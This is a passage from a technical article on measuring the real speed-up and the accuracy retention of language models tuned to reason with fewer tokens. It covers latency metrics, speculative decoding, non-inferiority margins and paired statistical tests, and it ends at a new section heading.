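Decoding speed is the number of tokens the model generates per second once it has started. Shortening the chain of thought reduces only the reasoning part of the last term. An agent that runs programs or searches the web adds a term for the time its tools take.

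### Which wait the clock measures

The definitions below come from Artificial Analysis, except the one for decoding speed, which comes from NVIDIA's *AIPerf Metrics Reference*, the manual for a tool that times model servers.

| Term | What it measures | Effect of a shorter chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | From sending the request to the first token of any kind | None, if the server sends the reasoning as it is generated |
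| Time to first answer token | From sending the request to the first token after the reasoning | Falls |
| Decoding speed | Tokens per second after the first token | Little or none |
| Time to finished answer (end-to-end time) | From sending the request to the last token | Falls by the same number of seconds as time to first answer token |

Time to finished answer is the better default for an efficiency claim. It measures the wait for someone who needs the whole answer before using it, such as a programmer waiting for a file to run. For someone reading a reply as it appears on screen, the relevant wait is the time to first answer token. Time to first token, which can be a reasoning token, mostly reflects the queue and the prompt, so a model that starts reasoning after half a second and answers ten minutes later does very well on it.

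Published figures don't always use these terms in the same way. NVIDIA warns that its older tool, GenAI-Perf, ignores reasoning tokens and so records the "time to first token" only when the answer begins. Its newer tool, AIPerf, records it when the reasoning begins. A shorter chain of thought therefore appears to cut time to first token sharply when measured with GenAI-Perf, but has almost no effect when measured with AIPerf. *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft from the internet-standards body IETF, explains that times measured on the user's machine include the network delay, while times measured on the server leave most of it out.

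MLPerf, the best-known industry speed test, does not reward shorter reasoning. The server version of its DeepSeek-R1 test scores tokens per second, subject to limits of two seconds to the first token and 80 milliseconds for each later token (MLCommons, 2026). A model tuned to answer in half the tokens would score about the same as its base model. A 10,000-token response could take more than 13 minutes and still meet both limits. MLPerf also measures gpt-oss's speed on routine, low-effort tasks and its accuracy on a separate set of hard problems, so the two results come from different answers.

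### Caveling's coding example in seconds

Caveman's friends-and-items programming task shows how much the choice of measure matters. Inkling 2 Mini's output was 934 tokens and Caveling-2-Mini's was 204, including the 149-token answers and a few formatting tokens. Suppose both models start after half a second and generate 140 tokens per second, close to the speed in Caveman's own timed tasks.

| | Inkling 2 Mini | Caveling-2-Mini | Ratio |
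|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | 778 | 48 | 16.2 |
| Output tokens | 934 | 204 | 4.6 |
| Time to first answer token | 6.1 s | 0.8 s | 7.2 |
| Time to finished answer | 7.2 s | 2.0 s | 3.7 |

Judged by reasoning tokens alone, the model would be 16 times faster, but the user gets the finished program only 3.7 times sooner because both models also spend about half a second starting up and 1.1 seconds writing the answer. Even with no reasoning at all, the speed-up on this task could not exceed about 4.5 times.

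"Output speed" can also mislead in this example. Since November 2026, Artificial Analysis has calculated it by dividing output tokens by the full duration of the request, including the wait for the first token. By that definition, Inkling 2 Mini runs at 130 tokens per second here and Caveling at 104, because Caveling has the same half-second wait but produces fewer tokens. Caveling would look 20% slower even though it finishes sooner. NVIDIA excludes the wait for the first token from its per-token figures, but still advises comparing runs at equal output lengths, or reading the per-token time alongside the output length and total generation time.

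### Estimated and timed speed-ups

If reasoning took up all of the base model's time, Caveman's 43.1% cut would make the model 1 ÷ (1 − 0.431) = 1.76 times faster. When reasoning takes up only a share of the time, the formula becomes

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − reasoning's share of the time × cut in reasoning tokens)

| Reasoning's share of the base model's time | Speed-up from a 43.1% cut |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.76 |
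| 96% | 1.71 |
| 80% | 1.53 |
| 50% | 1.27 |

By this formula, Caveman's estimate of 1.71 fits a workload in which everything except reasoning takes about 4% of the time. That's plausible for competition mathematics, where a short answer follows thousands of reasoning tokens. In the coding example, everything except reasoning took 22%.

An average speed-up also depends on the averaging method. Suppose one benchmark's tokens fall by 20% and another's by 66.2%, an average cut of 43.1%. Their speed-ups are 1.25 and 2.96, which average 2.10. But if the base model took equal time on each benchmark, the combined work would finish only 1.76 times faster. Dividing the base model's total time by the tuned model's total time avoids this problem.

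Caveman also timed both models on a pair of tasks, building a small browser game and then converting it to 3D. Inkling 2 Mini used 336,715 tokens in 41.3 minutes, and Caveling used 167,655 in 19.5 minutes. Caveling therefore used 2.01 times fewer tokens and achieved a 2.12-times speed-up, because it also generated tokens slightly faster, at about 143 per second against 136. The times include repairs. When a game failed an automatic check or a person's play-test, the model received the errors or notes and tried again, so one unlucky bug could add minutes to either total. Caveman ran the pair on one seed and reasonably describes the result as an illustration of its benchmark results.

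Until November 2026, Artificial Analysis estimated end-to-end time from average reasoning tokens and output speed. It now times each request, runs every test under concurrent load and averages the results over five days. A developer comparing two models can replace such an estimate with a smaller test, sending the same prompts to both models on the same machine, alternating between them, and recording when each request starts and finishes.

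A few studies report timings as well as token counts. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* used a small second model to detect when reasoning had become repetitive, then cut the reasoning off. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) added single tokens that stand for common phrases, so models could write the same reasoning with fewer tokens. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) trained small models to keep about half of their reasoning on request and timed them on GSM8K.

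| Study | Hardware and load | Fewer tokens | Speed-up if time followed tokens | Timed speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stop When Reasoning Converges* | Four GH200 chips | 26.2% | 1.36 | 1.15 to 1.40 |
| *Shorthand for Thought* | H200 GPUs | 8.1% | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* | Batches of 16 questions | 50% (target for the reasoning) | up to 2.0 | 1.22, 1.30 and 1.43 |
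| Caveman, game tasks | One pair of tasks, one seed | 50.2% | 2.01 | 2.12 |

The GSM8K result falls furthest short. Halving the reasoning doesn't shorten the answer, and the models may not have reached the target. Batching is another likely cause, because if the software waits for all 16 responses before starting the next batch, the longest response determines how long the batch takes.

The 1.12 speed-up for *Shorthand for Thought* is an average over three models, whose times fell by 14.1%, 13.1% and 4.4%. This much variation between models suggests that a single timing is a rough measurement, and that a gap of two or three percentage points between token savings and time savings means little.

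Checking for a stopping point during generation takes time. In the timings for *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, a competing method that can cut tokens ran slower than letting the model finish, because such methods repeatedly interrupt the reasoning to generate trial answers. A model fine-tuned to stop early avoids that delay.

### Long prompts, busy servers and tools

Reading a long prompt can take longer than writing the response. Anand (2026), in *Getting 101 tok/s from Inkling 2 Mini in vLLM on one GB10*, tuned Caveling's base model on a small NVIDIA desktop machine until it generated 101 tokens per second for a single request. With a 32,000-token prompt, the first token took 9.7 seconds to arrive. If the coding example had followed a prompt that long on this machine, the wait would have fallen from about 18.9 to 11.7 seconds, a speed-up of 1.6 instead of 3.7.

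Caveman's nine benchmarks include a long-context test with prompts of 64,000 to a million tokens. Unless the server had already processed and stored (cached) those prompts, the speed-up on that test was probably well below the average. Caching helps most in long conversations, where each request repeats nearly everything that came before.

Handling more requests at once slows each response, even when the server produces more tokens per second overall. Anand's machine produced 195.7 tokens per second across four simultaneous requests, or about 49 for each. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, sent bursts of requests to Qwen3-8B on a single GPU. Going from 8 simultaneous requests to 56 tripled the total output and roughly halved the speed of each response. A 45-second deadline left time for about 1,500 tokens per response at the lighter load and 600 at the heavier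 one, and the share of reasoned answers that arrived in time fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. A derivative that needs 500 tokens where its base model needs 1,200 would meet the deadline at both loads, while the base model would meet it only at the lighter one.

Shorter responses can also shorten the queue, in which case the speed-up exceeds the token ratio. In the simplest textbook queue, where a server handles one request at a time, the average time from arrival to finish is the processing time divided by the fraction of time the server is idle. If requests take 10 seconds each and keep the server 80% busy, users wait 50 seconds on average. Halving the processing time leaves the server 40% busy and cuts the average wait to 8.3 seconds, a sixfold speed-up. The effect is weaker on model servers, which process many requests together, and it disappears if the operator fills the spare capacity with more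 customers. The speed-up on a busy machine may therefore be larger or smaller than the one measured on an idle machine.

Deadlines create a further problem because the slowest answers may be the most valuable. Barazandeh and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 5.5 simulated laboratory decisions about whether to accept or reject a sample. If an answer came too late, the system rejected the sample. At a 2.1-second deadline, reasoned answers that missed it would have been worth about five times as much as those that met it. Multiplying the on-time rate by the average value of an answer predicted about twice the benefit that reasoning delivered. The decisions were synthetic, so the size of this overestimate won't transfer, but its cause will apply wherever hard questions take longest. A derivative used under a deadline should therefore be measured by the share of questions it answers correctly and in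 time, which can't be calculated from average accuracy and average latency.

For agents, Artificial Analysis excludes tool time from its end-to-end times. That makes sense for comparing servers, but the user waits for the tools too. If an agent spends 10 minutes generating text and 10 minutes running tests, halving the generation time cuts the wait from 20 minutes to 15, a speed-up of 1.33. The derivative may also take more or fewer turns than its base model, which changes the total number of tokens.

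### Speculative decoding

Much serving software now speeds up generation with speculative decoding. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass. The software keeps the guesses before the first one the main model rejects, then adds one token from the main model. In Anand's set-up the draft model makes seven guesses, so each pass yields one to eight tokens. Thinking Machines supplies a draft model with Inkling 2 Mini, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026).

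The draft model saves time only if it predicts the main model's output well, so developers train it to do that. *Qwen3.6 27b DSpark* trained a draft model on text generated by a compressed version of Qwen3.6-27B and measured a speed-up of 1.28 to 1.36 times. If a developer retrains the main model to reason differently, a draft model made for the original may guess wrong more often, which would slow down each token and cancel part of the time saved by thinking less.

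ThinkingCap, the example release with public measurements, uses a small extra component called an MTP (multi-token prediction) head as its draft model. huginnfork's *ThinkingCap-Qwen3.6-27B-FP8* reports that, with three guesses per pass, 75.0% of guesses were accepted for an 8-bit build and 74.2% for BottleCap AI's own 8-bit version. For the base model, BestHub's *How Unsloth's MTP Boosts Qwen3.6 Inference Speed on Consumer GPUs* reports a community test in which 79.7% of guesses were accepted.

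These rates are enough to estimate what is at stake:

tokens per pass = 1 + guesses per pass × acceptance rate

With three guesses, the base model's acceptance rate gives 3.39 tokens per pass and ThinkingCap's rates give 3.23 to 3.25. ThinkingCap's average out-of-domain token saving implies a speed-up of 1.85, which this loss of 4% to 5% would reduce to about 1.76. The true loss may be smaller, because the base model's figure comes from a 4-bit version, different software and a single request to write a Flappy Bird clone, and code is often easy to predict. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Speculative Decoding* also warns that serving programs calculate acceptance rates differently. Nobody can tell from these numbers whether retraining hurt the fit, but running both models through one program on the same prompts would be an easy way to find out.

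A draft head that loads incorrectly slows generation far more than one that fits the model slightly worse. In *ThinkingCap Qwen3.6 27B NVFP4*, sakamakismile explains that BottleCap AI supplies the draft head in a separate file, and that people who compress the model must add it to the list of parts to leave uncompressed. Otherwise the serving program vLLM misreads the head and accepts none of its guesses, so the model generates only one token per pass. A derivative running this way that wrote half as many tokens would need about 1.7 times as many passes as a base model with a working head, so it could easily be slower.

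Even if the draft model fits perfectly, a token cut may also reduce generation time by a smaller percentage. Speculative decoding makes output speed depend on the type of text, which is why Artificial Analysis varies its prompts. Repeated checks mostly restate what the chain of thought already contains, so a draft model should guess them easily. If training removes mainly those tokens, it removes the ones generated fastest, and 43% fewer tokens would cut generation time by less than 43%.

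The benefit of speculative decoding also varies by machine. On RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, SemiAnalysis found that it raised the output of Qwen 3.5 397B from 974 to 1,372 tokens per second per GPU, or 41%. On NVIDIA's GB300 system, using a different precision and a higher speed per user, SemiAnalysis measured a rise from 2,800 to 10,224, or 265%. A timed comparison therefore needs to use the same speculative settings for both models and report the acceptance rate for each.

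### Separating shorter reasoning from faster tokens

Ignoring the queue and the prompt, the speed-up is a product of two ratios:

speed-up = (base model's tokens ÷ derivative's tokens) × (derivative's decoding speed ÷ base model's decoding speed)

Retraining a model to think less should change the ratio of token counts, while a different architecture, compressed weights or better serving software changes the ratio of time per token. If a paper reports only the product of the two, readers can't tell whether the training had any effect.

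By Artificial Analysis' figures, Inkling 2 Mini was 4.2 times faster per task than Qwen3.8 27B despite using 38% more tokens. The ratio of Qwen's tokens to Inkling's is therefore 0.72, and Inkling's output speed must be about 5.9 times Qwen's. The task times are estimates, since Artificial Analysis divides each model's tokens by its output speed instead of timing the tasks.

A model's architecture can also shorten its chain of thought. Thinking Machines found that a research version of Inkling 2 Mini with an adjustable number of loops wrote shorter chains of thought when it ran its middle layers more times per token. Each token then takes more computation, so the model saves proportionally less time than tokens.

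Compression has the opposite effect on the two ratios. On an AMD desktop chip, Sleeping Robots' *MTP Speculative Decoding* measured Qwen3.6 27B at 29.8 tokens per second in a 4-bit version and 18.7 in an 8-bit version. Comparing a 4-bit derivative with an 8-bit base model would therefore show a speed-up of about 1.6 even if response length stayed the same. Compression may also lengthen responses, as it did for Qwick.

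Some developers separate the effect of shorter output from that of other changes. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation model whose average latency fell from 3.00 to 0.76 seconds, a 3.95-fold speed-up, after its developers shortened its output, compressed the model and improved the software. They warn against crediting the whole gain to the training. The 95th-percentile latency fell by a larger factor, from 8.00 seconds to 1.70, which the developers attribute to the removal of needlessly long responses. On a desktop processor without an accelerator, the speed-up was only 1.53-fold.

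Token counts are least useful when a model does some of its reasoning without writing it down. In *latent reasoning*, the model updates internal vectors for a number of steps before it writes anything, which takes time but produces no tokens. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) reports that latent reasoning cut another recommendation model's average output from 2,840 tokens to 122, a factor of 23, but cut the time for 1,000 samples on the same hardware from 1,020 seconds to 295, a factor of only 3.46. At the original pace, writing 122 tokens per sample would have taken about 44 seconds in total, so most of the 295 seconds went on other work, such as running the latent steps and reading prompts.

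*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) timed such steps directly, running one question at a time on an RTX 3090. A latent step took 22 milliseconds, and a written token took 9.7. With five latent steps, the model took half as long as written reasoning and came within a point of its accuracy. With twenty, it nearly matched that accuracy but took 1.7 times as long as written reasoning, even though it wrote no reasoning tokens.

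## Testing whether accuracy has fallen

The usual evidence that a faster derivative is still accurate is a pair of scores less than a point apart, or a statistical test that found "no significant difference" between it and the original model. Neither is enough to show that accuracy has held. A gap is significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large. Chance easily produces large gaps in a small test, so a real loss usually goes undetected. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a review of medical studies, explains that cutting the number of patients makes a non-significant result more likely without making the two groups any more alike. In the same way, a developer who tried a derivative on 20 questions would almost never find a significant loss.

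### Fixing the acceptable loss in advance

Medical researchers have a standard way to show that a cheaper or safer treatment is not unacceptably worse than the existing one. Before the trial, they choose a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept in return for the new treatment's benefits. After the trial, they calculate a confidence interval, a range of values for the true difference that fits the data. *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* (Cuzick and Sasieni, 2022) explains that the largest loss in that interval has to be smaller than the margin.

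The difference is the derivative's accuracy minus the base model's. With a margin of 2 points, an interval from −1.5 to −0.2 passes, even though the derivative is almost certainly slightly less accurate. An interval from −3 to +5 fails, even though the derivative scored higher, because a loss of 3 points still fits the data. A small test gives a wide interval, so it now makes passing harder.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines an efficiency gain as non-inferior results with a reduction in the use of some resource that is larger than chance would explain. The claim that a model thinks less and answers just as well has this form.

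The developer has to fix the margin before the run, because afterwards it is easy to choose one that the result meets. A 2-point margin looks natural if the interval ends at −1.9, and a 3-point margin looks natural if it ends at −2.6. Guidelines from American and European drug regulators require researchers to set and justify the margin while planning a trial, according to *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

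Developers of language models rarely set a margin in advance. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original and found that none had one. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a number taken from the evaluation's own results. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, and several are probably true, but readers have no preset margin to check them against.

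Choosing the size of the margin is harder than fixing it early. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses 2 points because that is about the smallest difference its 2,000 test items can show. That is practical, but the size of the test then decides how much loss is acceptable. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends tying the margin to something that matters in use, such as an energy budget. For a model that thinks less, the trade-off between tokens and answers provides one:

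margin = tokens saved per question ÷ tokens that a correct answer is worth

If a developer expects to save 1,700 tokens per question, and users would use 100,000 more tokens to get one more correct answer, the developer should accept an accuracy loss of at most 1.7 percentage points. The margin should be smaller for users who would use more tokens than that to get one more correct answer.

### Comparing the models question by question

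Two models tend to get the same questions wrong, so a paired comparison, which compares their answers to each question, removes most of the variation caused by question difficulty. It uses only the *discordant questions*, which one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

On the 900 MMMU questions, the base model got 664 right and Qwick got 671. Horiuchi doesn't give the number of discordant questions, which only one of the two models got right, but the published test result implies about 157. Of these, the base model would have got about 75 right and Qwick about 82.

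| | Qwick right | Qwick wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model right** | 589 | 75 |
| **Base model wrong** | 82 | 154 |

If the models were equally accurate, each discordant question would be equally likely to favour either one, like a fair coin toss. McNemar's test gives the probability that 157 such tosses would split at least as unevenly as 82 to 75. That probability is 63% (p = 0.63), so the seven-question lead is no evidence that Qwick is better. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend a one-sided version that tests only for losses and is therefore more sensitive to them.

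A non-inferiority test needs a confidence interval for the difference in accuracy, and McNemar's test gives only a probability. The paired bootstrap is one way to get the interval. A program draws 900 questions at random from the 900, allowing repeats, keeps both models' results on each question it draws, and calculates the difference in accuracy. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. Horiuchi's bootstrap, which also kept the mix of subjects fixed, gave an interval of −1.9 to +3.4 percentage points.

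So Qwick passes a 2-point margin on MMMU but fails a 1-point margin. Without the pairing, the interval would have been about −3.3 to +4.8 points, and Qwick would have failed both.

Qwick only narrowly passes at a margin of 2 points. Without the grader's random picks, its lead is only five questions. If the interval keeps its width, its lower end moves to about −2.1, and Qwick fails. Some researchers, including Singh, use a 90% interval for this kind of test. The lower end would then be about −1.5 with the random picks and −1.7 without them, so Qwick would pass either way. A developer therefore has to choose the grader and the interval in advance, as well as the margin.

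The seven-question lead also understates how many answers changed. Qwick got 82 questions right that the base model had missed, and missed 75 that the base model had got right. Singh found the same pattern in 1,707 published comparisons of compressed models with their originals. The typical share of questions that only one of the two models got right was about five times the typical change in accuracy. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models had got different questions right.

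### How many questions a test needs

When two models are about equally accurate, the uncertainty in the difference depends only on the share of discordant questions and the number of questions:

standard error = √(share of discordant questions ÷ number of questions)

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured difference. If 10% of the 3,935 questions in Caveman's comparison are discordant, the interval is about ±1 point. If Inkling 2 Mini scored around 75%, a measured 100.5% of accuracy kept would then be consistent with true values from 99.2% to 101.8%. The 95.6% that Caveling kept at low effort is too far below 100% to be explained by chance, if Caveman used the same questions there. Narrowing the interval to ±0.5 points would take about 15,400 questions.

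The 10% assumption matters a lot. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B on 25,282 questions with sampling switched off, changing only the hardware or software, and between 1.3% and 2.8% of the questions were discordant. For compressed versions of the same model, the share was 4% to 13%. For Qwick on MMMU it was 17%, probably because both models sampled at temperature 1.0, so even two runs of the base model would often differ.

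A tester who doesn't know the share of discordant questions can estimate it. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p × (1 − p), where p is one model's accuracy. For the base model's 73.8% on MMMU, this rule gives 19%, close to the actual 17%. The table uses the rule to estimate intervals for Qwick's other results except LiveCodeBench, where the token cap probably affected the gain. Horiuchi measured the MMMU interval.

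| Benchmark | Questions | Qwick minus base model (points) | 95% interval | Passes 2 points? | Passes 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | −0.3 | −1.0 to +0.4 | yes | barely |
| MMMU | 900 | +0.8 | −1.9 to +3.4 | yes | no |
| IFEval | 541 | +0.4 | −2.2 to +3.0 | no | no |
| JMMLU (Japanese) | 987 | −1.0 | −3.0 to +1.0 | no | no |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | +2.0 | −3.8 to +7.8 | no | no |

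Qwick's 2-point gain on GPQA-Diamond comes from four more correct answers, 158 against 154, and the data are also consistent with a loss of more than 3 points. MMLU-Pro is much better evidence that Qwick's accuracy held, even though Qwick scored slightly lower there, because the test has 60 times as many questions.

These intervals describe a test that has already happened. To plan one, a developer needs enough questions for an equally accurate derivative to have a good chance of passing. Singh gives a formula for this:

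number of questions = 6.2 × share of discordant questions ÷ margin²

The margin in the formula is a fraction, so 2 points is 0.02. The formula is right for non-inferiority, where the constant 6.2 gives the derivative an 80% chance of passing with a 90% interval. Singh applies it to equivalence, where the model must be neither worse nor better by more than the margin. The chance of passing is then only about 60%, so Singh's own tables understate the number of questions needed.

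| Discordant questions | 2-point margin | 1-point margin | Half-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 3,100 | 12,400 |
| 10% | 1,500 | 6,200 | 24,700 |
| 17% | 2,600 | 10,500 | 42,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. A tuned model that really is slightly less accurate than the original also needs more questions. If it has lost half a point, showing that it is within a 1-point margin takes as many questions as showing that an equally accurate model is within a half-point margin.

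Generic sample-size calculators can underestimate the number of questions needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example that needed 1,028 questions. Three of five common formulas and tools gave 515 after the user made the obvious adjustment for pairing.

Testing takes less computing without the questions that the base model always gets right or always gets wrong. Kübler and colleagues ran a base model ten times on MMLU-Pro and removed these questions, which cut the test nearly in half. The shorter test still contained 86% of the discordant questions for a compressed model. Removing questions this way is riskier with a derivative that reasons less, because the derivative might now always miss a question that the base model always solves by thinking at length, and the shorter test would leave that question out.

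### Averaging over benchmarks

If Caveman averaged accuracy kept across its nine benchmarks the same way it averaged token cuts, a benchmark with a few dozen questions counted as much as one with a thousand. Suppose its AIME set had 30 problems and the base model solved 24. Solving one more would raise accuracy kept on AIME by 4.2% and the nine-benchmark average by nearly 0.5%, enough to account for all of Caveling's reported gain. Caveman took the mean of two AIME runs, so Caveling would need to solve the extra problem in both.

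Averaging ratios also gives extra weight to benchmarks on which the base model does badly. A rise from 20% to 22% counts as keeping 110% of the accuracy and cancels out a fall from 90% to 81%.

Pooling instead gives every question the same weight, which can change the measured loss considerably. ThinkingCap scored 0.5 points below its base model on MMLU-Pro and 1.7 points below on GPQA-Diamond. The equal-weight average of the two is a loss of 1.1 points, but pooling the 12,230 questions gives 0.5. The pooled figure is more precise, but GPQA-Diamond barely affects it.

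Kübler and colleagues use three tests because each can miss some losses. The pooled test works best when a loss is spread over many benchmarks. The second test takes the benchmark with the largest loss relative to its uncertainty and checks whether chance would produce one that large somewhere in the set. The third combines the separate p-values and is a compromise between the other two. For one Llama-3.1 8B variant that stored part of its working memory at lower precision, accuracy fell by only 0.8 points overall and rose on one benchmark. All three tests detected the loss, with a pooled p-value of about 0.00002. A test that treated the original and modified models' scores as independent would have missed it.

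### Chance in the answers and in the questions

A benchmark score depends partly on chance, both in the model's sampling and in the choice of questions. Wang calls these prediction noise and data noise. The spread between runs with different random seeds reflects only prediction noise, because the questions stay the same.

Wang illustrates the gap with two models whose answers never change from run to run. One gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and the other gets 52. The spread between runs is zero, but another 100 questions of the same kind could easily reverse their ranking.

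BottleCap AI ran each ThinkingCap benchmark five times and reports 95% intervals "across seeds", which show how much the scores might change if someone repeated the test on the same questions. The base model scored 85.5% on GPQA-Diamond, with a reported interval of ±1.4 points. An interval that allowed for a different set of 198 questions would be roughly ±4 to 5 points.

The difference between two models' scores is less sensitive to the choice of questions than either score alone, because a hard question usually lowers both. Wang found that on MATH500 the data noise in a paired difference was typically less than half the prediction noise of a single run. Averaging five runs cuts the prediction noise by a factor of about 2.2, so the data noise would then be at most about as large as the prediction noise. If ThinkingCap's benchmarks behave similarly, including both kinds of noise would make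 the interval for each accuracy gap up to 1.5 times as wide as one based on seeds alone. BottleCap AI could calculate the exact width from its per-question results.

The right interval depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, on the questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, on the wider set of questions like them. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's summary, *New Report*, points out. A claim that a derivative is as capable as its base model is about generalized accuracy, because users won't be asking the benchmark's own questions.

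Repeated runs are still worth doing. Wang estimates that a typical pair of models must differ by about 8 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, before a paired test of single runs can detect the difference. Averaging many runs lowers that to between 2 and 4 points. But five runs on 198 questions aren't equivalent to one run on 990, so a tester who uses the bootstrap should draw whole questions, each with all its runs, and keep questions about the same document together. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, notes that correcting for such groups can more than triple standard errors.

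Similarity between questions in the same subject can affect a comparison even on a very large test. Kotawala compared neighbouring models among the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps were too small to establish reliably, and the number rose to six when the analysis accounted for this similarity.

A tester can also check the procedure on cases where the answer is known. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and then compares the model with a deliberately damaged version, which should show a loss. For a derivative, the tester could run the base model twice for the first check, and could probably use the base model at its lowest effort setting as the damaged version for the second. If the test can't detect the loss at lowest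 effort, it is unlikely to detect a smaller one in the derivative.

### Reading ThinkingCap's twelve results together

Most of ThinkingCap's accuracy gaps are too small to interpret separately, but all twelve out-of-domain results together say more.

| Benchmark | Base model | ThinkingCap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 80.7 | 84.3 | +3.6 |
| System-prompt adherence | 80.6 | 81.5 | +0.9 |
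| SuperGPQA | 64.0 | 64.0 | 0.0 |
| MMLU-Redux | 93.9 | 93.9 | 0.0 |
| C-Eval | 90.6 | 90.3 | −0.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 85.9 | 85.4 | −0.5 |
| RealWorldQA | 82.4 | 81.9 | −0.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 85.5 | 83.8 | −1.7 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 76.2 | 74.2 | −2.0 |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 62.6 | 60.2 | −2.4 |
| Claw-Eval (agent tasks) | 87.0 | 84.4 | −2.6 |
| HMMT | 88.0 | 84.7 | −3.3 |
| **Mean** | **81.5** | **80.7** | **−0.7** |

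Only three gaps are clearly larger than the variation between runs once the reported intervals for each pair are combined. These are ThinkingCap's gain on LiveCodeBench and its losses on MMLU-Pro and Claw-Eval. Its largest loss, 3.3 points on HMMT, could be chance because the intervals there are so wide.

Eight scores fell, two rose and two stayed level. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, ten changes would split at least that unevenly about 11% of the time. This sign test is weak because it ignores the size of each change, and 11% is only slight evidence of a general loss. Using the sizes gives an average change of −0.7 points, with a 95% interval of about −1.9 to +0.5. On average, ThinkingCap would therefore just meet a 2-point margin but not a 1-point one.

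LiveCodeBench changes the result more than any other benchmark, and its gain may come largely from the token cap. Without LiveCodeBench, the mean loss is 1.1 points, the interval for the change in accuracy is about −2.0 to −0.2, and the sign test gives a p-value of 4%. That looks like a real, small loss, but the 4% deserves less weight than it would if the exclusion had been planned, because dropping a benchmark after seeing its result makes p-values unreliable, even with a good reason. Rerunning LiveCodeBench with a higher cap would give better evidence than either calculation.

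ThinkingCap most likely loses about a point on unfamiliar benchmarks while using a little over half the reasoning tokens. Many users would accept that trade-off, but BottleCap AI doesn't mention any loss when it describes the model as having the "capability of Qwen3.6-27B".

### Results that helped to choose the model

ThinkingCap's accuracy rose by 0.1 to 3.2 points on all seven in-domain benchmarks, whose datasets also supplied training questions, but fell on eight of the twelve others. A model can learn a dataset's format and typical kinds of question without getting better at anything else. The in-domain average is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy on new tasks, and BottleCap AI is right to report it separately.

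Selecting a model by its score on a benchmark is harder to detect than training it on that benchmark. Developers usually produce many versions of a derivative, test them all and release the one that scores highest. Each score is partly luck, so the highest probably overstates that version's accuracy. BottleCap AI's intervals suggest that GPQA-Diamond scores vary by 1 to 2 points from run to run. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the highest-scoring of ten equally accurate versions will score on average about 2.3 points above its true accuracy. That is more than Qwick gained on GPQA-Diamond, one of the two benchmarks Horiuchi used to choose the final version.

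That choice was made for brevity, so it probably inflates the token savings more than the accuracy. But if the search also discards versions whose accuracy has dropped, it will tend to keep versions that scored well by luck. Rerunning the test with new seeds would remove the luck in the sampled answers, but not any accidental fit to those particular questions.

Testing on many benchmarks creates a similar problem. With a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, a derivative that has lost nothing has a 37% chance of showing a statistically significant loss on at least one of nine. Statisticians therefore require stronger evidence from each test. *CoVeR* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, shows how to report the result. It fixed its margin of 2 points before the main run, applied such a correction to all its tests, and also gave results for margins of 1 and 1.5 points. Every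 comparison passed at 2 points, and the paper reports that one dataset remained undecided at 1 point.

Requiring a pass on every benchmark needs no correction for multiple comparisons, but it is very demanding. If an equally accurate derivative has an 80% chance of passing each of nine independent tests, it will pass all nine only 13% of the time. A developer would do better to name one main test in advance, such as the pooled difference, and use the separate benchmarks to look for problems. A developer choosing among many versions can fit one statistical model to all their scores, as Mandujano Reyes (2026) does in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, to account for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons.

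The best protection against selection bias is a test that was not used for selection. Horiuchi wrote 384 synthetic prompts for such a test, or had them generated, and kept them out of training and selection. Qwick passed the test, which Horiuchi ran only once, after fixing the weights and the conditions for passing, so the model could not be adjusted to the result.

The test is well designed but small. If 10% of the prompts were discordant, the interval would be about ±3 points, so a loss of 2 points could easily go unnoticed. The test also used temperature 0, while the public benchmarks used 0.6 or 1.0, and its synthetic prompts may differ from what users ask. A few thousand real questions at the recommended settings would be a much stronger test. The developer could also publish the margin beforehand and the per-question results afterwards, as Singh recommends.

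Developers who write their own hidden test still know what is in it. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that tests models on datasets their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Outside researchers can contribute the datasets, and developers can submit models. If a developer submitted a derivative and its base model together, neither training nor selection could have influenced the comparison. A paired test would also require NIST to release results for each question.

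## Finding the tasks on which shortened reasoning does worse

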